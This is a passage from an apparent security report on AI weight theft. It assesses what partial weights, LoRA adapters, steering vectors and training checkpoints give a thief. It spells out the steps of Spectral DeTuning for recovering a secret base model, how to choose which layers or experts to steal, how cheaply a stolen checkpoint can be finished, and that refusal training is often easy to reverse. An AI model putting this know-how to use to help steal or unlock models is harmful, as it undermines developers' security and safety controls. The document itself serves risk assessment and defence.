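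### A few bits of every weight

A leak can also contain part of every weight. Suppose a model's weights are stored in 8 bits each and a thief learns the top four bits of every one. That narrows each weight to 16 neighbouring values out of 256, so a guess in the middle is off by at most eight steps. This is about as accurate as plain rounding to 4 bits, after which large models still perform fairly well. The bottom four bits are nearly useless on their own, because they leave 16 candidates spread across the whole range.

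The DeepSteal attack of 2022 exploited a hardware weakness to read some bits of image classifiers' weights from memory, then used training to fill in the rest. Those networks were small, and collecting enough bits from hundreds of billions of weights would take much more work.

### Who chooses the missing parts?

The pruning results come from people who had the whole model and could choose what to remove, which matters most for experts. A.X K2 uses eight experts per token in each of about 60 layers. In each layer, a thief with a random half of the experts would be missing four of those eight on average, and would have all eight less than 0.4% of the time. Lasby and colleagues delete the experts that contribute least, so their 2% loss is weak evidence of how well a random half would work.

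Layers are easier to choose without running the model. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, which doesn't require running it at all. The shortened model did badly at first, but after repair it performed nearly as well as one made with the careful method. A thief could follow the same rule by copying the earliest layers first and making sure to include the last one. Someone who breaks into a single machine can't choose which layers to take, and a run of layers from the middle of the model would be of little use.

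The thief in Brown and colleagues' model has a lot of choice about which experts to take, however. The thief already controls a server holding the unencrypted weights and might well be able to run the model to find out which experts matter. Someone who wants only one dangerous skill may need even fewer experts. Lasby and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned for a single task kept their quality with just one expert left.

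Taking fewer weights raises the thief's chance of success. In the earlier example of a 4.5-bit copy leaving a text-only service, the theft took 1,688 days and had an 18% chance of success. Suppose nine tenths of the model's weights are in experts and the thief leaves half of the expert weights behind. Stealing the remaining 55% of the model would take 928 days, with a 40% chance of success. This assumes that the losses from pruning and compression don't make each other much worse, which is plausible for code but untested for a long cyberattack.

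A developer that interrupts a theft needs records of which files the thief copied, because it can't tell from the number of gigabytes alone whether the thief has a working model.

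## What does an adapter reveal or carry without its base model?

Unlike an interrupted copy of the weights, an adapter is a complete file, but it contains very little of a model. The example adapter for A.X K2 has less than a ten-thousandth as many numbers as the model. An adapter's usefulness to a thief depends almost entirely on whether the thief also has the base model.

### A correction to a matrix

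Mistral 7B, a small open model, works with lists of 4,096 numbers, and some of its attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 entries of such a matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrix W0 and trains only the adapter's two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

Here B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, 0.8% as many as the full matrix. The developer chooses the adapter's rank, which is 16 in this example. The software also multiplies BA by a fixed constant. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that the method could cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and that it performed at least about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the models tested.

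Given an input list x of 4,096 numbers, the adapted layer computes W0x + B(Ax). A reduces x to 16 numbers and B expands those to 4,096, which gives a small correction to W0x. Someone with only the adapter can compute the correction but not W0x. They also lack every part of the model that the adapter doesn't change, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

The thief can't calculate W0 from the adapter either. The values in A and B depend on W0, because training adjusted them with W0 in place, but 131,072 numbers aren't enough to determine the 16.8 million in W0. The file does reveal part of the architecture. The shapes of A and B show the dimensions of the matrices they modify, and the number of pairs shows how many matrices the developer adapted.

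If the base is public, none of this protects the fine-tuned model. The thief can download the base, add BA and have the exact fine-tuned model, so the gap recovered is 100%. Suppose a company used LoRA to make Kimi K3 better at breaking into networks. Everything the company added would be in the adapter, and the thief could download the other 5.6 terabytes from Moonshot for free.

If the base model is secret, a stolen adapter is of little use until the thief also gets the base. The developer still has a reason to keep track of leaked adapters, because anyone who steals the base later can use them.

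### How much fits in an adapter?

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of high enough rank learned just as well. Low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store. Adapters also did worse when they modified only the attention matrices and not the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters.

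Reinforcement learning seems to need very little adapter capacity. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model learns about one bit from each attempt at a problem, because each attempt ends with a single reward. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and rank-1 adapters matched ordinary fine-tuning.

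DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts. By the same arithmetic, that is about 660 kilobytes of information. The lab predicts that an adapter could reproduce the result, though it didn't test this. If a developer taught a model to carry out long network attacks in the same way, the difference between the trained model and its base might fit in a very small file. The file would still need that base, because this kind of training mostly reinforces things the base can already do occasionally. (Far smaller trained updates can also unlock better reasoning in some models.)

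*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures the knowledge an adapter can store more directly, by training adapters to memorize sequences of random tokens. Nobody can predict a random sequence, so any success must come from information the adapter stored during training. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence.

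A rank-16 adapter on a tiny model with 2.2 million weights stored 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when training adjusted the whole model. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. That range is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, that whole models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

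Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, with about 40 million parameters, could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a good language model can compress ordinary text to roughly one bit per token, so 10 megabytes would cover about 80 million tokens, or 60 million words, which is several hundred books. The capacity figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, and real training would use the space less efficiently, but an adapter could plausibly hold the text of a specialist's library. It is far too small to hold everything a model learns from trillions of tokens of pretraining.

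An adapter large enough to store new knowledge may still only bring out knowledge already in the base model. *Bits That Count* proposes to tell whether fine-tuning added knowledge or brought out existing knowledge by measuring how many bits of predictive information the model absorbs during fine-tuning.

### Moving an adapter to another base

Keeping a base model secret would protect much less if a thief could use its adapters on a public model, but adapters don't transfer easily between models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that adapters for the image model Stable Diffusion XL can't be used directly even on a smaller model distilled from it.

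*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to convert an adapter from one base model to another without training data. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple rank-1 patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The software finds the strongest patterns in the two base models' matching matrices, computes a transformation that aligns them, and applies it to the adapter. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the paper's 16 combinations of model and test.

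| Target model and test | No adapter | Converted adapter | Adapter trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-c (science questions) | 68.38 | 70.65 | 70.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-c | 71.44 | 75.20 | 73.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.57 | 56.67 | 60.92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HellaSwag | 49.80 | 49.95 | 51.80 |

Xia and colleagues report that converted adapters raised scores by 0.848% on average and trained ones by 0.976%, a much smaller gap than in their table, where the 16 results average 0.67% and 1.32%. About four fifths of the converted adapters' total gain comes from the two ARC-c results above. On HellaSwag with Llama 3.2 3B, where training helped most, the converted adapter recovered only 2% of the gain. Even trained adapters added little on these multiple-choice tests, so the results can't show whether a difficult skill would survive conversion.

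The bigger obstacle for a thief is that the conversion needs the weights of the source base. An older method, Trans-LoRA, avoids comparing weights through a form of distillation. It runs the source model with its adapter to write synthetic training data, then trains a new adapter on that data, so it also requires a working source model. According to *GRAFT* (2026), LoRA-X works only on adapters trained under a special constraint.

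*GRAFT* uses an ordinary adapter as the starting point for training on a different base model, with the task's own data. A thief with good data for a dangerous task could try something similar, but much of the resulting ability might then come from the data rather than the adapter.

### Recovering a secret base from several releases

LoRA fine-tuning can also leak a base model even if nobody steals an adapter. A developer might keep the base secret but publish several versions fine-tuned for, say, chat, coding and medicine, with the adapters merged into the weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that someone with enough of these versions can often recover the base weights almost exactly. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, needs no training data and doesn't run the models.

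For any one matrix, release number i is W_i = W0 + M_i, where W0 is the same in every release and M_i is a correction of rank 16 or less. The method alternates between estimating the corrections and estimating W0:

1. Average all the releases to get a first guess at W0.
2. Subtract the guess from each release, and use SVD to keep only the 16 strongest patterns of what is left. This is the best rank-16 estimate of that release's correction.
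3. Subtract each estimated correction from its release and average the results to get a better guess at W0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

The first guess is wrong by the average of all the corrections. The low-rank fit can gradually separate this average from each correction, because the average mixes patterns from every release, while each correction has only a few strong patterns. Horwitz and colleagues found that it helps to start with rank 1 and raise the rank whenever progress stalls. In their Stable Diffusion experiment, over 95% of layers reached high precision with this method, compared with under 40% without it.

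The attacker doesn't need to know the rank of each correction in advance. Subtracting one release from another cancels the base weights W0 and leaves the difference between the two corrections. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the corrections' ranks. Comparing many pairs gives the individual ranks, and this worked in all of the hundreds of combinations Horwitz and colleagues tried. Subtraction also shows when a release came from a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

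### How many releases are enough?

Counting equations and unknowns for one 4,096-wide matrix gives a first answer. Each release supplies one equation per entry. The unknowns are the 16,777,216 entries of W0 plus 130,816 for each correction. (The two thin matrices have 131,072 entries, but 256 of them are redundant because different pairs can have the same product.)

| Releases | Equations | Unknowns |
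|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,908,032 |
| 2 | 33,554,432 | 17,038,848 |
| 3 | 50,331,648 | 17,169,664 |

One release is never enough, since any rank-16 matrix could be the correction. Two are not enough either, even though they seem to provide enough equations, because many of the equations are redundant. Subtracting one release from the other leaves a rank-32 matrix, which can be split into two rank-16 corrections in infinitely many ways. A third release is enough if the corrections point in unrelated directions, because any direction that appears in both W_1 − W_2 and W_1 − W_3 must then belong to the first release's correction.

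In practice the method needed more than three. The next table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true weights, averaged over layers, so a drop of 2 means the typical error became ten times smaller.

| Base model | Releases used | Rank | One release as it is | Average of releases | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
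| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on preferences | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered Stable Diffusion weights were typically off by about a billionth, and the recovered model generated nearly the same images as the original. In the examples that Horwitz and colleagues print, the recovered Mistral base produced the same text as the original. Recovering Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

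The logarithm makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it reduces the influence of a few layers that converged badly. In one Stable Diffusion run, the plain mean squared error implies that the method's weights were only about seven times closer to the true weights than those from simple averaging. The images still matched closely, so those layers apparently didn't matter much.

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a public site where hobbyists share them, which makes that test fairly realistic. Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral adapters themselves and adapted only the attention matrices. All the base models in these experiments were already public, so the researchers could compare the recovered weights with the originals. A real attacker couldn't do that, but could measure how well the recovered weights and the corrections fit the releases, and this fit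 tracked the true error almost perfectly.

### Where the recovery fails

Spectral DeTuning relies on the corrections being low-rank. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, so subtracting a low-rank pattern no longer isolates the base. Horwitz and colleagues leave this case open and call it probably the hardest. Recovery also gets less accurate with higher-rank adapters. In one series of tests on the image classifier, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, which is about as bad as using a fine-tuned release unmodified. Publishing the releases at 4 bits per weight should also make the recovered weights less accurate, because rounding errors aren't low-rank.

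The method can recover only what the releases have in common. If a developer did all its safety training first and then made several specialized versions with LoRA, the attacker would recover the safety-trained model, not the original base. The attack can undo safety training only if each release was safety-trained separately.

Someone who steals a single adapter can recover the base model much more simply if the merged model is public. Subtracting the adapter's update from the merged weights (W0 = W − BA) gives the base weights to within rounding error. A developer that publishes a fine-tuned model but keeps the base private therefore has to protect the adapter as carefully as the base.

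Horwitz and colleagues worry that attackers could use the recovered base model because it has had no safety training. That is a real concern, but attackers who can recover the base already have the full weights of the fine-tuned models and can often reverse their refusal training, so the base may not add much to the public baseline. It would add more if fine-tuning had removed dangerous knowledge through unlearning.

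Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that run on customers' devices. The developer removes the four strongest patterns from each base matrix and moves them into the adapters, which work properly only with keys held in protected hardware. Without the keys, Stable Diffusion produced collapsed images, and a score for how well its images match their captions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Spectral DeTuning did not recover the original weights.

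Retraining was a more effective attack. Fine-tuning the damaged base on 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original, which seems to overstate how well their defence worked. Someone who obtained the keys for several adapters could also compute several merged matrices, which Spectral DeTuning could then exploit.

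### What weight differences reveal about training data

An adapter is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, so it carries traces of the fine-tuning data. This matters when the data are themselves hazardous, such as unpublished weapons research.

An adapter may have memorized some of its training data. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers in the training data of an adapter for a small Qwen model. Each number contains 26.4 bits of information. Fine-tuning on example answers stored 4.5 of those bits when a number appeared once in the data, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model never produced the right number and so was never rewarded for it. An attacker might not manage to extract everything the adapter stored.

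In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find a substitute for the hidden training data. Their method needs both the base and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model labels a large collection of public text, and the method then selects the examples that would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

One experiment used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages got 80% of the articles right, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The method closed nearly two thirds of the gap between random passages and real data on this task, about 40% on a second task, and about a third on another.

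The chosen passages had a training effect similar to that of the hidden data, but their content was different. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, they were barely closer to the real data than random passages were. Finding such passages therefore doesn't reveal the text of hazardous documents used for training. But when Morris and colleagues mixed real training examples into the public collection, their results improved as the share of real examples grew, so the method may help someone locate hazardous documents that have already leaked there.

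The subject of the training data is easier to discover. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their hidden states over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states during generation. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the difference translated into words about cooking, and adding it made the model put recipes into unrelated answers.

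An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that had no clues but could ask 50 questions did so for 39%. For finer details, the success rates were 30% with the clues and 1% without them. The traces were strong because the training data were narrow. Broad chat training left almost none, and mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow data weakened them so much that the agents mostly failed.

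A thief who can run both the base and fine-tuned models can ask the fine-tuned one about the hazardous subject directly, so the traces mainly help the thief work out what to ask. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data may hide the subject, but Minder and colleagues did not test whether it also removes memorized passages. If the base model is public, an adapter trained to imitate hazardous documents needs about as much protection as the documents themselves.

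## Can a steering vector supply a capability, or only unlock one?

A steering vector is far smaller than an adapter, about 14 kilobytes for a model the size of A.X K2. On maths tests, a handful of vectors can give a base model most of the benefit of a full training run. But nearly all the capabilities they bring out seem to have been in the model already, and a vector made for one model often loses much of its effect in another.

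### Adding a direction to the hidden state

The usual way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two sets of texts, one with some property and one without it, and record the hidden states at one layer. The vector is the difference between the averages:

v = average hidden state with the property − average hidden state without it

While the model writes, the software adds this vector to the hidden state h at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

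new hidden state = h + αv

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) on texts about the sea and (2, 1, 4) on other texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (0, 4, −3). Adding it at strength 1 to a hidden state of (1, 2, 3) gives (1, 6, 0), which is closer to the sea average, so the model should shift towards writing about the sea whatever the user asked about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes vectors for single nouns in nearly this way, subtracting the average hidden state over many nouns from the hidden state for one of them.

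A steering vector adds the same numbers to the hidden state every time, whereas an adapter's correction depends on its input. If the next step multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adding the vector v at strength α gives W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv. W belongs to the receiving model, so the vector's effect depends on how that model's later layers process it.

### How much can one vector hold?

A vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each holds 114,688 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 163,840 takes about 17.3 bits, so the vector could in principle encode about 6,600 tokens.

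*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this capacity a model can use. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed, put one trainable vector in front of the input, and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text with over 99% of tokens correct. A Llama 3.1 8B vector can theoretically hold about 3,900 tokens. The method worked for up to 1,568 tokens from a book, but only 792 tokens of random words. The model's ability to predict English accounts for much of the difference.

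A vector can hold two or three pages of text, but reading it requires the right model. An ordinary steering vector should hold much less, because averaging over many texts blurs the details of each one.

### Better reasoning from 26 bytes

The smallest update with a large effect comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, isn't a steering vector, but it raises the same question in an extreme form. It takes the two strongest patterns in each weight matrix, recombines them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the numbers that control the mixture:

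new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ...)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the model's own weights, and the P matrices are random. Only the v's are learned, and many weight matrices share the same ones. The table shows Morris and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard maths problems with reinforcement learning.

| Numbers trained | Average on six maths tests | AIME 2024 | Share of the full gain in the average |
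|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.3 | 3.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 16.0 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 87% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 20.0 | 100% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which a person could copy onto a scrap of paper. No limit on outgoing traffic will stop that.

The paper's text reports a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but its results table lists the same model's starting score as 88.2%, which makes the gain under four points.

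The training method mattered a lot. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on worked answers instead of rewards, the model reached only 83% on GSM8K. They suggest that the update has to absorb many irrelevant details of wording from a worked answer, while a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on actual steering vectors. The researchers studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length before answering. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained one vector per type to make the base model produce sentences of that type.

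The base model then solved problems while the thinking model ran alongside it. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's hidden state determined which vector to add, and a small network set its strength. The table shows five of the nine pairs. MATH500 is a set of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Base model | Training of the thinking model | MATH500: base / with vectors / thinking | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
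|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 50% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% | 32% |

Across three tests, the vectors recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, but the figures in their table average about 8% unless you include a ninth model that had both kinds of training. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones, but they acknowledge that their way of training vectors may have worked badly for distilled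 models.

The controls support the idea that the vectors themselves contribute to the recovery. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full system recovered about 77% of the gap. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Keeping the real vectors but choosing among them at random recovered only 20 to 28%, and adding them at random moments recovered −8% in the small model and 28% in the large one.

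Those last two controls matter most for a leak. The 76% figure depends on having the thinking model available throughout, and a thief with that model wouldn't need the vectors. A thief with only the vectors would need another way to choose when to use each one, and choosing at random recovers about a quarter of the gap at best.

### Was the ability already there?

The objection that these models could nearly do the tasks already is partly right, and some of the most dramatic results shrink when the baseline is better.

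Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector per layer with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1% to 70% on GSM8K, compared with 76% when they trained all its weights. The vectors probably did not supply the whole skill, because Venhoff and colleagues measured the same base model at 46% on GSM8K. They also measured Qwen2.5-1.5B at 52%, while the steering paper reported under 1%. The steering paper counted an answer only if the model put it in a particular format, so the base models probably solved many problems without getting credit.

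With Venhoff and colleagues' scores as the baseline, the vectors still recover about 80% of the gap for both models. This figure is rough because the two groups used different prompts and grading, but the gain doesn't seem to come entirely from formatting.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, shows that a useful vector may contain very little. The group trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. No later layer processes it, so it adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible next token. The vector closed over half the gap to full training, mostly by making the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A public baseline that leaves out prompting tricks like this will make a leaked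 vector look far more valuable than it is.

Even so, an artifact that only made existing skills more reliable could turn a nearly harmless model into a dangerous one. The simulated network attack described earlier takes 32 steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 72% of the time. None of these papers tested whether an artifact can have this effect, and Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond maths.

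How much a tiny update unlocks also depends on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. If that trend continues, the largest open models will be the easiest to unlock this way.

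Small changes can also affect refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced it to one direction in the hidden states of each of 13 open chat models. Later work complicates this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

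### Tests on new knowledge

Méloux and Cerisara (2024), in *Novel-WD*, tested more directly whether a vector can teach a model something it has never seen, which maths tests can't show. They used 338 facts new to Wikidata, such as who someone had married. They trained a prefix, a pair of vectors with 8,192 numbers in all, that the first layer of BLOOMZ-7.1B processed as if it were earlier text. They then asked the model to complete reworded versions of the facts.

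About 55% of prefixes trained on one to three facts taught the model at least something. Accuracy peaked at 29%, compared with 3 to 6% for the unmodified model. Prefixes trained on more than 20 facts didn't help at all. Adapters with 480 times as many parameters did worse, though both used the same training settings, which may not have suited the adapters.

This is very little knowledge compared with the 1,568 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues fitted into one vector. The two results come from different models, but the tasks also differ. To answer a reworded question, a model has to connect the fact to other information, which it doesn't need to do when repeating a text word for word. A dangerous skill would require such connections for thousands of facts.

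In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in adapters. They taught Qwen3-4B invented associations based on map data. Higher-rank adapters learned more of them than low-rank ones but damaged unrelated abilities. The trade-off was weaker for maths, which the model already partly knew.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A prefix of six trained vectors was enough to make such a network optimally predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The network had already trained on that kind of coin, among many others, so the prefix only had to select it.

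The next experiment used a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the best prediction for the next flip is just under 80% heads. A network trained on coins of every bias predicts about 92%, because its training included coins that nearly always land heads. No prefix made the network predict this new kind of coin optimally, but changing its weights could. The boundary between unlocking a capability and supplying one isn't completely clear, because trained prefixes could make even untrained networks predict fairly well, and it's hard to know which tasks are new to a large model.

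### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector leaked from a closed model will help someone with a public model only if it also works in that model. The two models' hidden states may differ in length. Even if the lengths match, the number at a given position may represent different things, such as the sea in one model and verb tense in the other.

Closely related models are the easiest case. Sinii and colleagues swapped trained vectors between base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. On average, a borrowed set of vectors gave the receiving model 37% of the gain it got from its own. Results ranged from −34%, where the borrowed vectors made the model worse, to 94%.

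For less similar models, researchers fit a map between their hidden states. They run both models on the same texts and find a matrix M and a constant b such that

hidden state in model 2 ≈ M × (hidden state in model 1) + b

Adding αv in the first model then corresponds to adding αMv in the second. The constant b drops out because it is the same with and without the vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) used maps of this kind to transfer vectors from small models to large ones. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that vectors translated from a Gemma model to a Llama model did somewhat worse than vectors made in Llama itself.

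In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) took vectors that affect whether a model makes harmful tool calls and tested transferring them to larger models in three families. In one family, the transferred vector had a stronger effect than one made in the larger model, and in the other two it had a weaker effect. They cite work by Oozeer and colleagues from 2025 that transferred safety-related vectors in a similar way.

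Fitting the map requires hidden states from both models, so a thief can't do it with only a vector from a closed model, and wouldn't need to if they could run that model. Anyone with suitable texts can make a vector for a public model directly. The texts used to make a leaked vector may therefore be more useful to an outsider than the vector, because they work with any model.

The exception is a closed product built on public weights. Anyone who adds the leaked vectors to the public model gets exactly the company's version, so the vectors need the same protection as an adapter.

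## What do checkpoints and earlier versions give away?

Unlike an adapter or a steering vector, a checkpoint is a complete model that someone can run or keep training. Developers save one every so often during training in case a machine fails, and they also keep unreleased finished versions, such as the base model. Safety training usually comes near the end, so many of these copies have much of the released model's ability without its training to refuse harmful requests.

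### How ability grows during training

Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023, comes with 154 checkpoints per model, spread over about 300 billion tokens of training. The group found that the models acquire some knowledge late in training. Only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps did the larger models begin to do better on arithmetic questions with numbers common in the training text than on those with rare ones. A checkpoint from the first third of training might therefore write fluent English and still lack much of the specialist knowledge that makes a finished model dangerous.

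A model's abilities can also change a lot at the end of training. The Allen Institute trained the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on about 4 trillion tokens. It then added a short final stage using selected material that included plenty of maths, while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The developers ran this stage three times, using 50 billion tokens each time, and averaged the resulting weights. The model's score on the school maths test GSM8K rose from about 24% to 67%, while its MMLU score rose only from about 60% to 64%. Someone who stole the checkpoint from just before the final stage would have a model that had completed 96% of its training but had only about a third of its final maths score.

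That sounds like good protection, but the missing 4% is also the cheapest part to supply.

### The cost of finishing a checkpoint

DeepSeek has published enough figures to put a price on finishing. Its V3 report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 180,000 per trillion, plus 119,000 to extend the model to long documents. The later paper on R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the V3 base, gives 147,000 GPU-hours for everything added on top. DeepSeek prices a GPU-hour at $2. The cost of getting from a checkpoint to a model like R1 is then

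cost to finish = (remaining pretraining + long-document training + R1 training) × $2

| Starting point | GPU-hours still needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,930,000 | $5.9 million |
| Checkpoint at 5 trillion tokens | 2,030,000 | $4.1 million |
| Checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens | 1,130,000 | $2.3 million |
| Finished V3 base | 147,000 | $0.3 million |

A thief who has the base model can skip 95% of the computing. The remaining work would take 512 GPUs about 12 days, and it greatly improves the model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's score on the AIME 2024 maths contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

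The middle rows probably overstate what a thief would have to pay. DeepSeek held its learning rate constant for the first 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it, and OLMo 2 shows how much a short final stage can add. A thief with the 10-trillion-token checkpoint could lower the learning rate over, say, 200 billion tokens instead of 4.8 trillion. That would cut the total to around 300,000 GPU-hours, or $0.6 million, for a somewhat weaker model, though nobody has published a test of how much weaker.

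However, these figures leave out failed experiments, staff and data. Post-training also takes a bigger share in other models. It took about 16% of the training time for the largest Olmo 3, and may well take more for developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The thief also needs problems to train on and a way to grade the answers. Both are easy to find for school maths, but training a model to carry out long network attacks requires realistic networks for it to attack.

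Anthropic and OpenAI both describe testing unreleased "helpful-only" models, which have had the usual post-training but have not learned to refuse. They need these because testers learn little about whether a model could do a dangerous task if it refuses to try. Someone who stole a helpful-only model would have essentially the full capability immediately, with no further training. This saves the thief only a little work compared with stealing the released weights, since refusal training is often easy to reverse. But a developer that guards the released model closely and keeps the helpful-only version on a less secure research server still leaves the capability exposed.

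### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

How useful a stolen base model is depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or just makes it use its existing skills more reliably, which is disputed. If it just improves reliability, someone with the base model already has nearly all of the finished model's skills.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

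pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its tries and the trained version on 60%. With 128 tries, the base model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. If training also made the model stop trying an unusual approach that solved another problem 1% of the time, the base model would have a 72% chance of solving that problem in 128 tries, while the trained model would never solve it.

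Yue and colleagues found roughly this. They compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama models on six maths tests, and did similar comparisons for code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

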